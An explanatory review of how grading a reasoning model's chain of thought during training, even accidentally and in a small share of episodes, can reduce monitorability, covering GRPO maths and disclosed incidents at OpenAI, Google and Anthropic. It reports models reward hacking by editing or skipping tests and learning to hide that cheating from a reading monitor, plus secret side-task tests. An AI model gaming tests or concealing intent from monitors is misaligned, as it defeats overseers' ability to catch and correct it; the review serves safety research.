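# How small a share of training episodes can change a model's reasoning habits

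## How rewards in training shape a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its thinking before it gives an answer or takes an action. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. On a hard mathematics problem, it can run to thousands of words, including false starts. On a programming task, it alternates with actions such as opening and editing files. Developers read the trace, usually with the help of a second model, because it often shows what the first model is about to do. For example, models that cheat on a programming task have often written in the trace beforehand that they would cheat.

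The training that produces a model's chain of thought can also spoil it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, in a small part of training, they had accidentally given the chain of thought to the programs that score their models' work. The AI safety group Redwood Research reports in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that this happened in 8% of attempts for three Anthropic models and 1.5% for one OpenAI model. There is still no agreed answer to the question these disclosures raised of whether pressure in so few attempts can change how a model reasons everywhere.

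### One step of training

People first got chains of thought from ordinary chatbots by using prompts such as "Let's think step by step." This reasoning was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the chatbots wrote. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) contrasts this with reasoning models, which learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, where a model's attempts are scored and the high-scoring ones are reinforced.

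This training is made up of episodes. In each episode, the model attempts one task, and a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward. The grader may be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with an answer key, or another language model that reads the attempt and scores it. Tasks whose rewards are computed the same way form an environment, and a large training run mixes many environments.

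The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such run in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step, the training program drew 32 questions, sampled 16 attempts at each from the model, scored all 512 attempts and slightly adjusted the model's parameters. The run took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million episodes.

The adjustment follows a rule known as the policy gradient. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each from probabilities that its parameters determine. The parameters therefore also fix the probability of any whole attempt. For a task $s$ and attempts $a_1, \dots, a_G$, training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

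$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s)\right]$$

as *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) writes it. Here $\pi_\theta(a_j \mid s)$ is the probability of the attempt, and the advantage $A_j$ measures how much better than its rivals the attempt did. A positive advantage makes the text of the attempt more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Working implementations also limit how far one step can go and penalise drift from an earlier copy of the model.

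There are several ways to compute the advantage. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek used again for R1. It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same task:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In an invented example, a model makes a group of four attempts at a programming task. The grader gives 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In attempts A and B, the model cheats with identical code that recognises the tests and returns the expected values. It describes the trick in A's chain of thought but not in B's. In C and D, it tries to solve the problem properly and fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes cheating more likely, but because A and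 B get the same advantage, the scores don't favour either chain of thought over the other.

Had all four attempts passed, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have taught the model nothing, a weakness of the method that *RePO* (2025) points out. Only differences in reward between attempts at the same task carry a signal. (Some versions, including the one in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), skip the division by the standard deviation. They keep the subtraction.)

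### Why the reasoning changes when only the answer counts

It may seem that a grader which looks only at the answer leaves the chain of thought alone. It does not. Write $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer that follows it. The log-probability of the whole attempt splits in two:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid s) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s, z)$$

The policy gradient multiplies the terms for the reasoning and the answer by the same advantage. In *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an attempt receives the normalised reward, so a good answer and the reasoning before it both become more likely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the result as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful in reaching a high-reward answer.

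R1-Zero, the first model in the DeepSeek paper, earned reward only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the proper tags. During training, its chains of thought grew steadily longer and came to include checking and changes of approach. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The model's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

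Answer-only reward therefore strongly shapes the reasoning, but only for its usefulness in reaching a rewarded answer. This changes when the grader can also read the reasoning. If the grader takes half a point off A in the earlier group of four attempts for announcing the trick, the rewards become 1 for B, 0.5 for A, and 0 for C and D. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so B has an advantage of +1.51 and A has one of +0.30. Training then reinforces B five times as strongly as A, although their code is the same and B differs only in not mentioning the trick. The grader's designer presumably hoped to discourage cheating. An honest attempt that passed the tests would also have benefited, but the group contained none, and training can only reinforce what the model produces.

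Reasoning pressure is any dependence of the reward on what the chain of thought says, and developers sometimes apply it deliberately. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. DeepSeek also used one model to score R1's reasoning and answers for safety, and another to score only the final summary for helpfulness, so as to interfere less with the reasoning. Length penalties, which developers use to save computing costs, also affect the text. They don't always make it less useful to a reader, as the title of *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states, but that paper also cites an earlier experiment in which models under a word-count penalty began cheating in Chinese.

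Rewards can also make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They chose three models because their chains of thought had become less revealing, and monitoring improved in all three.

Rewards can also shape reasoning that graders never read. Korbak and colleagues warn that if graders reward final outputs for looking good, the reasoning may start to look good too, because the same parameters produce both. This spillover makes it harder to separate training episodes that put pressure on the reasoning from those that do not.

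### Why developers want the text left alone

The property at stake is monitorability, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating or relied on a particular hint. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), for how well people can tell what a system is doing from all the available evidence. The chain of thought is a large part of that evidence. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read it did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and final outputs.

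Graders score a model's outputs during training, so the model learns to keep certain things out of them. Korbak and colleagues argue that if nobody scores the chain of thought, it may still contain those things, including an intention to misbehave. An unscored chain of thought is useful as evidence because it hasn't been shaped for a reader.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, to monitor a reasoning model during training on programming tasks. GPT-4o was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. OpenAI then lowered the reasoning model's reward whenever the monitor found a "bad thought". The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated, and the monitor now missed almost all of it. OpenAI advised developers against strong pressure of this kind and has kept a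 policy against grading the chain of thought. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reaffirms that policy after such grading happened by accident.

The policy gives up some benefits. In the same 2025 experiments, light pressure on the reasoning made models perform and behave better, and Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of supervision over the reasoning could substantially improve alignment. OpenAI objects that developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

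### The tendency to say and the need to say

A chain of thought can become less informative in two ways. The model may stop writing out reasoning that it never needed to write, or it may learn to do internally what it once had to work out in writing. The first is a change in what Korbak and colleagues call the *propensity* to think out loud, and the second is a change in the *necessity* to do so.

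A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A long enough chain of dependent steps will not fit into one pass, so the model needs to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model that could answer straight away may still explain itself, but only out of habit, which training can change.

Researchers can test whether a model needs its reasoning for a given answer by making it reply without any. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) count the reasoning as necessary if the model would give that answer less than 1% of the time without it. They show that even necessary reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer. Suppose a model diagnosing a patient must first convert the laboratory values into familiar units. It has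 to write out the conversion, but it can take the patient's age into account in a single pass and leave no trace in the text. In one of their diagnosis tasks, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it.

Monitoring depends on whether the model needs to write about the particular thing the monitor is meant to detect. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring is dependable only when that thing takes up a long enough unbroken stretch of the model's computation and no one has trained directly against its written reasoning.

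Such protection is unlikely to cover an intention to cheat on a unit test, because the trick in the invented example is simple and a capable model could probably carry it out without writing about it. Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, guesses that training against the chain of thought mostly changes what models tend to write and does little to make them better at thinking without writing. If so, a small amount of pressure can change the written reasoning more easily, because it only has to make some sentences less likely and doesn't have to teach the model a new ability.

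Models may need a written chain of thought less over time anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretrained models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over the content of its chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Accidental grading is therefore one of several influences, and measuring its effect requires separating it from the others.

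### Share, count, strength and consistency

"A small amount of pressure" can mean several things. For example, a training run might have one million episodes spread evenly over 50 environments. In one environment, the grader is mistakenly shown the chain of thought and gives lower scores to attempts in which the model admits to taking a shortcut.

The share of affected episodes is 2%, and the count is 20,000. Strength is how much of the variation in reward the chain of thought accounts for within those episodes. Redwood Research suggests a natural way to measure it: compare the rewards from a grader that sees the reasoning with those from one that does not, and divide the difference by the standard deviation of the reward. If sight of the reasoning typically moves a mark by 0.1, and marks have a standard deviation of 0.4, the strength is 0.25. (A deduction that hit every attempt equally would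 vanish when GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the part that varies between attempts counts.)

Small changes to the run pull these quantities apart:

| The run | Share | Count | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2% | 20,000 | 0.25 |
| With another million unaffected episodes | 1% | 20,000 | 0.25 |
| Ten times as long, with the same mix | 2% | 200,000 | 0.25 |
| With a grader that gives the reasoning less weight | 2% | 20,000 | 0.05 |

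Consistency also depends on the other 980,000 episodes. If admitting a shortcut never affects the reward in those episodes, the only pressure on candour comes from the faulty grader, which pushes the model towards silence. But if the model does better in many of them when it writes down its whole plan, including shortcuts, ordinary training encourages candour far more often than the faulty grader discourages it. Spillover could shift the balance back towards silence. If graders elsewhere punish final answers that confess to a shortcut, those episodes may also discourage admissions in the model's reasoning, even though nobody intended them to.

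The dispute is over whether share, count, strength or consistency determines the effect. If share does, the extra million clean episodes should roughly halve the damage. If count does, they should make little difference, and the run that lasts ten times as long is the bigger concern, although its share is still 2%. If strength does, a grader whose scores barely depend on the reasoning may be harmless even when it is given a great deal of it. If consistency does, we can't predict the outcome from the numbers in the table without also knowing what the rest of training rewards.

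## What happened when laboratories graded the reasoning

OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a penalty for "bad thoughts" put pressure on the reasoning in every episode, so it shows what can happen when the share is 100%. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe the experiment, and the earlier success that prompted it, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. While OpenAI was training its then most advanced model on programming tasks, GPT-4o checked the model's attempts for cheating. The model had found two tricks that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could count how many cases GPT-4o had caught. It caught 95% when it could read the model's chain of thought, actions and final outputs,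 and 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs.

GPT-4o recognises plans to cheat so well that a developer may be tempted to use its verdicts as a reward signal, hoping to train the monitored model to stop making such plans.

### Pressure in every episode

Baker and colleagues gave a less advanced reasoning model small codebases in which some tests failed. The model earned its reward by making all the tests pass. The researchers told it not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted a successful attempt as cheating if any test failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure missed other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program, but editing the tests was the trick the model learned most easily.

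When only passing the tests earned a reward, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and it did so openly in its chain of thought. By halfway through the run, GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, could identify almost every cheating attempt from the chain of thought alone. The monitor hadn't been improved. It caught a larger share because rewarding only the outcome had made the model's reasoning more explicit about the cheating.

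The researchers then trained a model on the same tasks with one change. An attempt now earned its reward only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o did not flag its reasoning. This rule is harsher than the half-point deduction in the invented example of four attempts, where attempt A announced its trick and still got a small positive advantage. Under the stricter rule, A would earn nothing and its advantage would be −0.58, the same as for the two failed attempts, so training would discourage it. Attempt B, which cheated silently, would have an advantage of +1.73 and be reinforced.

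The model under pressure cheated less than the first model and solved more tasks honestly. In a typical case of cheating that GPT-4o missed, the model considered a few fixes in its chain of thought and named some functions to check, then edited a test so that it would pass whatever the program did.

The hidden cheating took time to develop. In another comparison, Baker and colleagues let each model attempt a task up to 32 times, stopping when GPT-4o accepted an attempt. Early in training, the model under pressure produced more honest solutions than the other model, and its accepted attempts contained no more cheating than the other's. About a quarter of the way through the run, cheating in the pressured model's accepted attempts began to rise quickly, while the other model's stayed low. By the middle of the run, the other model often had all 32 attempts rejected because it kept writing that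 it would cheat.

A model can earn a reward like this one by solving the task honestly or by cheating in a way the monitor doesn't notice. Reinforcement learning can increase either behavior, depending on which is easier to learn, and in this run it seems to have increased both. The grading rule and the share of affected episodes stayed the same throughout, but only a developer who stopped early would have had a more capable model that was just as safe. The amount of training under pressure made the difference, although the model was also learning to cheat during that time. Baker and colleagues could see the change only because they had built tasks in which they could detect cheating without the monitor. Developers rarely have such a check for the full range of tasks in a large training run.

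The result may not apply to other cases. The monitor read only the chain of thought, so even a blatant change to a test might not trigger it. Editing a test also takes so little planning that the model doesn't need to write about it, but more elaborate cheats may require written reasoning. The researchers left open whether hidden cheating would appear in all environments at once or at different rates if the model trained on a wider variety of tasks.

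They also point to a weaker pressure that involves no grader. While training the more advanced model, OpenAI used GPT-4o's warnings to decide which faults in the environments to fix. A trick was therefore likely to stop working if the model described it in its reasoning, but could keep earning rewards if the model didn't mention it. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence that this affected the model. If it did, the reasoning would have changed even though the share of episodes with a graded chain of thought was zero.

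### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google described an accident with a similar result. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong.

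During training, words related to reward hacking (getting the reward by a route the task's designers did not intend) became 61% less frequent in the model's text, but features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in hacking. Then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. The number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. On these assumptions, the model mostly added hacks that it didn't mention, and only slightly reduced the number it did mention. The large fall in hacking-related words is harder to explain. The model may have become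 briefer or milder about the hacks it still mentioned, or the word count may include text unrelated to actual hacks.

Google also did a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. Long training on these tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the decline in the other run by itself. Random differences between the two runs could still account for part of the decline, but comparing them gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different models would.

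The effect was also less complete than in OpenAI's experiment. Google's model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, whereas OpenAI's monitor missed almost all of the cheating. The difference might be due to a weaker penalty, a shorter run or a smaller share of affected episodes. The run shows that accidental grading can make a model hide its shortcuts, but the passage that Cheng quotes doesn't give the share of affected episodes, so we can't tell from it how little grading is enough.

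### Three episodes at Anthropic

Anthropic's accidents affected models it later deployed. Redwood Research attributes the first, in Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities, as Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether it wanted to keep the chain of thought away from the training signal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic later clarified the matter.

A technical error then exposed reasoning during the training of Claude Opus 4.6. It touched fewer than 0.01% of samples, or less than one in ten thousand, mostly near the end of training. Such a tiny share might seem negligible, but Redwood Research finds it plausible that the error affected the model's behaviour, because the end of training can be especially influential. Later training has less opportunity to reverse a change made at that stage. (An audit of random samples would also have struggled to find an error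 this rare.)

The third and largest error came to light with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily internally and offered to a limited group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computed the reward had access to the chain of thought. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM tasks. Any change in other kinds of work would therefore have had to spread from these areas.

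The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's review of the OpenAI incident gives 8% for all three models, but Anthropic gives that figure only for Mythos Preview and no figure for the other two. The three models may have had different mixes of training tasks, so the faulty environments could have made up a different share of each run.

A grader that can see the reasoning puts pressure on it only if the reasoning affects the score. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would probably give the same score with or without the chain of thought. In some of the affected environments, however, the reward came from a preference model, a language model that scores responses by how much people would be expected to like them. Such a model could easily give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning was rambling, rude or frank about cutting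 corners. Anthropic accepts that the exposure "would have applied some supervision" to the reasoning. But its 8% figure covers both kinds of reward, so the share of episodes in which the reasoning influenced the score could be a good deal smaller.

### What Anthropic's tests can tell us

Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets, and it ran several tests of those abilities.

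In one test, the researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that it was not using its exact phrasing as a private code. The test could not show whether the model had left something out, because a paraphrase of an incomplete explanation is also incomplete.

SHADE-Arena, another test, addresses the worry about hidden intentions more directly. It gives a model a secret side task alongside its main work and measures how often the model completes it without giving itself away. With long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable change in the model's control over what it writes. On a similar test that Anthropic built to resemble its staff's everyday use, Mythos Preview did slightly better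 or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting.

The 3.8% can't be attributed to the 8% alone. Mythos Preview is far more capable than its predecessors and may be better at keeping secrets for that reason alone. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, was also trained with the same error, so it isn't a clean baseline. And the test measures whether a model can hide something when instructed to. That ability could improve without the model becoming less likely to mention its shortcuts in ordinary work, or vice versa.

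Anthropic chose not to train the model for such tests by rewarding it for getting past a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because it expected this to produce unrealistically good results. The company therefore assumes that direct pressure can teach a model to keep secrets, but is uncertain whether an accidental, diluted form of that pressure did so.

A clearer answer would require training the model again without the error and comparing the two versions. Even that would leave other influences on the reasoning in place, several of which extend well beyond the 8%. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned by imitating transcripts from previous Claude models. Those models had learned from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of the example transcripts with tools that could read the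 chain of thought. Such filtering changes which examples the model imitates, even though it gives no reward.

Redwood Research suspects that spillover from graded output matters more than the accidents. Spillover is more likely in Anthropic's models because they do not sharply separate their thinking from their output, and sometimes think in the output, where graders are supposed to look. Redwood Research guesses that this is one reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

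Some of the training probably had the opposite effect. After Mythos Preview took reckless actions in early internal use, Anthropic added training environments where the transcript already contained misbehaviour when the attempt began. These taught the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. They targeted the model's conduct rather than its private reasoning, but could have made it more candid in both.

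### A grader with no visible effect at OpenAI

OpenAI discovered its own error when it built a system to automatically detect training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's findings and discussed them with OpenAI staff, the system found that language models acting as graders could read the reasoning of several recent models during training. Training for GPT-5.4 Thinking used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes.

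The 1.5% may overstate the share of training that included such grading, because OpenAI's account leaves unclear whether the figure applies to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only to a portion of it. Redwood Research assumes the worse case in its calculations.

OpenAI examined the strength of the pressure directly by comparing graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader disagreed about as rarely as two graders without access whose instructions were worded slightly differently. OpenAI therefore could not distinguish the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of a small change in the grader's prompt, though this does not show that the effect was zero.

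OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so for that model there is only a comparison over time, which could miss a drop caused by the grading if other influences raised the score.

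Based on this evidence, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, but it doubted that the measurements would detect a change in something the model rarely writes about.

In Google's accident, the grader penalised shortcuts, so a model that wrote about taking one could easily lose reward. In OpenAI's, the reasoning barely affected the graders' scores. This difference in pressure could explain the different outcomes even if the share of affected episodes had no influence. Anthropic's case is harder to compare because the share is known, but there is no published estimate of how much the reasoning affected the rewards.

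The table sets the cases side by side. A dash means that there is no figure or test result to report.

| Model | Share affected | Where in training | What the grader did with the reasoning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | All episodes | Programming tasks, throughout the run | Withheld the reward if a monitor flagged the text | Less cheating, but the monitor missed almost all that remained |
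| Google's small experimental run | Not in the passage Cheng quotes | A run outside production | Applied a penalty for shortcuts to the text | Silent hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks; mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the exposure |
| Claude Opus 4 | — | — | Had access; effect on scores unknown | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% of samples | Mostly near the end | Had access; effect on scores unknown | — |
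| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, later error | No figure from Anthropic; 8% according to Redwood Research | — | Had access; effect on scores unknown | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | Computer use, office tasks and some technical subjects | Reward code, including some preference models, had access; effect on scores unknown | Success at secret side tasks with long reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8%, for unknown reasons |
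| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories, possibly of only part of the training | Reinforcement learning, extent unclear | Had access, with no measurable effect on scores | Monitorability score fairly constant; no repeat of the training |
| GPT-5.4 Instant | — | Reinforcement learning | Had access, with no measurable effect on scores | Monitorability score unaffected when OpenAI repeated the training |

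## The case that a small share changes little

If the chain of thought hardly ever affects the reward, training should barely change how the model reasons. Buck Shlegeris estimated the size of this change in a footnote to his review of the OpenAI incident for Redwood Research. He considers a case where the chain of thought's effect on the reward has a standard deviation one ten-thousandth as large as that of the reward as a whole. He estimates that training on a given number of these episodes changes the reasoning about as much as training on one ten-thousandth as many episodes in which the chain of thought accounts for all the variation in reward. By this linear rule, a million episodes of the first kind would change the reasoning about as much as a hundred of the second.

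In the hypothetical run of a million episodes, the faulty grader handled 20,000 with a strength of 0.25. The linear rule counts these as 5,000 fully affected episodes. With the grader that gave the reasoning less weight, at a strength of 0.05, they count as 1,000.

### Why weak pressure should add up slowly

The rule comes from the policy gradient in its plainest form. Write the reward as $r(y) + \varepsilon\, c(z)$, where $r(y)$ depends on the answer, $c(z)$ depends on the chain of thought, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The update then has two parts:

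$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid s)\big] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid s)\big]$$

Only the second part comes from grading the reasoning, and it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If the learning rate is also small, each step barely changes the model, so successive steps push in nearly the same direction and their effects add up. A hundred steps with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ then move the reasoning about as far as one step with $\varepsilon = 1$.

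Shlegeris states both conditions: plain policy gradients and small learning rates. He knows of no strong evidence against the linear scaling, but adds that the teams that run reinforcement learning at leading labs probably know much more about it than he does.

The rule converts weak episodes into an equivalent number of strong ones, but it doesn't measure how much damage the strong ones do. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a penalty for "bad thoughts", hidden cheating began to rise quickly only about a quarter of the way through the run. Halving the number of affected episodes might therefore prevent most of the harm or almost none of it, depending on how far past that point training continues.

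The calculation also leaves out clean episodes. If the invented run had a million more of them, its 20,000 affected episodes would still count as 5,000. So the rule is more reassuring about weak pressure than about a small share. A small share helps if it means few affected episodes, or if the other episodes push the reasoning in another direction.

### Redwood Research's verdict on OpenAI's evidence

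For GPT-5.4 Thinking, both the share of episodes in which the grader saw the reasoning (1.5%) and the reasoning's effect on scores seem to have been low. But OpenAI's comparison of graders with and without access to the reasoning could have missed a small effect. Shlegeris thinks two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time merely because their prompts differ, so OpenAI could have missed a 1% rate of disagreement caused by the reasoning. He conservatively assumes that each such disagreement moves a score from the top of the scale to the bottom. Even then, the reasoning would have decided the score in only about one in 6,700 episodes (1% of 1.5%).

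The model's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the grading. Shlegeris calls the two findings together moderately strong evidence that the grading did not affect monitorability. Before seeing them, he thought the effect could plausibly be huge and easy to measure, and the findings rule that out.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model, yet it did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Shlegeris finds this compelling for those properties, but he expects others to change at different speeds. He would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments on the properties that worry him, such as how often a model mentions bad intentions.

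Overall, Shlegeris says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that he would otherwise have had after learning of the accident. He tentatively leaves a roughly 3% chance that the grading taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things. If it did, developers might have lost a warning sign, and the problem could spread to later models that learn from these models' outputs. But he expects that even such a model's reasoning would probably still make it clear when the model was trying to do damage. The main effect would be to make a model's bad goals harder to discover, with less effect on catching the model when it acts on them.

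These percentages are one reviewer's judgement and depend on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Shlegeris mostly relied on the evidence OpenAI provided and set aside its unsupported reassurances. He considers the case "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively. OpenAI also has not disclosed the size of its training run, and a tiny fraction of a very large run can still be a lot of training.

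### When a tiny penalty is not weak

GRPO breaks the first of Shlegeris's conditions, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group. Take a group of eight attempts that all pass their tests, which would normally teach the model nothing. Now suppose a grader that reads the reasoning docks one attempt by an amount $\delta$. The mean falls by $\delta/8$, which leaves the docked attempt $7\delta/8$ below the mean and the other seven $\delta/8$ above it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8$, so the docked attempt has an advantage of

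$$A = \frac{-\tfrac{7}{8}\,\delta}{\tfrac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,\delta} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

The size of the penalty has cancelled out. The advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.001, and it would be the same if the attempt had failed its tests outright. (Working code adds a very small constant to the denominator, often a millionth, so the cancellation does fail for penalties close to that size.)

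When four attempts in a group pass and four fail, the difference between passing and failing determines the standard deviation, so a small penalty changes the advantage only slightly. The table shows the gap in advantage between a penalized passing attempt and the other passing attempts.

| Group of eight | Penalty | Gap with GRPO | Gap without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 0.1 | 3.02 | 0.1 |
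| All pass | 0.001 | 3.02 | 0.001 |
| Four pass, four fail | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Four pass, four fail | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Tied groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that all eight attempts at a problem would get the same mark 44% of the time.

The linear rule can be badly misleading here because Redwood Research's proposed measure of strength divides by the standard deviation of the reward over the whole of training, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation within one group. Suppose the faulty grader in the invented run docks 0.001 for admitting a shortcut. With a standard deviation of 0.4 across the run, the strength is 0.0025, and the 20,000 affected episodes count as only 50. But if 44% of the groups would otherwise have tied rewards,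 and the grader docks some but not all of the attempts in each, differences in reasoning account for all the variation in reward within groups that total 8,800 episodes.

Several research groups have come across this effect while trying to improve models in other ways. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, wanted to discourage models from repeatedly checking an answer they had already reached. They showed that when every attempt in a group is correct, GRPO's signal hardly depends on the size of the penalty for the extra text. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived much the same result for a bonus or deduction of at most 0.05.

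The most direct test is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained small language models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The models also got a small reward for predicting what they would observe next, which could change an episode's total by no more than 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, this small reward was nearly the only difference between attempts. The models learned to predict perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward, and success fell to 1% or less each time. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation and changed nothing else, success was 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% for a model with no prediction reward.

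Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same size, which the model could not influence. Success dropped to 23.4%, but the model did not collapse. So the amplification seems most dangerous when the model can control what earns the small reward, and a model can easily control whether it writes a sentence admitting to a shortcut. But the prediction reward was present in every episode, so the experiment shows that a small reward can have a large effect but doesn't show whether a rare one can.

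The harm the division can do is also limited. Bay and Yearick's formula implies that a group with one penalized attempt moves the model about two thirds as far as a group split evenly between passes and failures, if the attempts differ equally in other respects. Even a tiny penalty therefore has about as much effect as an ordinary difference between passing and failing, but no more. The size of the penalty also still mattered over a whole GRPO run in Chang and colleagues' experiments, presumably because many groups contained both right and wrong answers. Their smaller penalty gave better accuracy and reduced length less than one two and a half times as large.

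The effect of a small penalty on the reasoning depends on how noisy the grader's scores are. If scores for equally good answers vary at random by 0.05, that variation sets the standard deviation, and a penalty of 0.001 hardly matters. If they vary by much less than the penalty, the penalty dominates. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation, where reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores and GRPO amplified the meaningless differences into an "illusory advantage". The risk to the chain of thought is probably greatest when the grader is a language model that reads the reasoning but gives only a pass or a fail, with an occasional small deduction. A program that runs tests also produces many ties, but it seldom checks the reasoning.

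Developers can avoid the effect by changing how they compute the advantage. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which skips the division by the standard deviation. They wanted to stop very easy and very hard questions from getting too much weight, but the change also keeps a small penalty small, as the last column of the table shows. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tried this when training models to make recommendations, after working out that GRPO could give a suggestion backed by one person out of 40 the same advantage as one backed by all 40.

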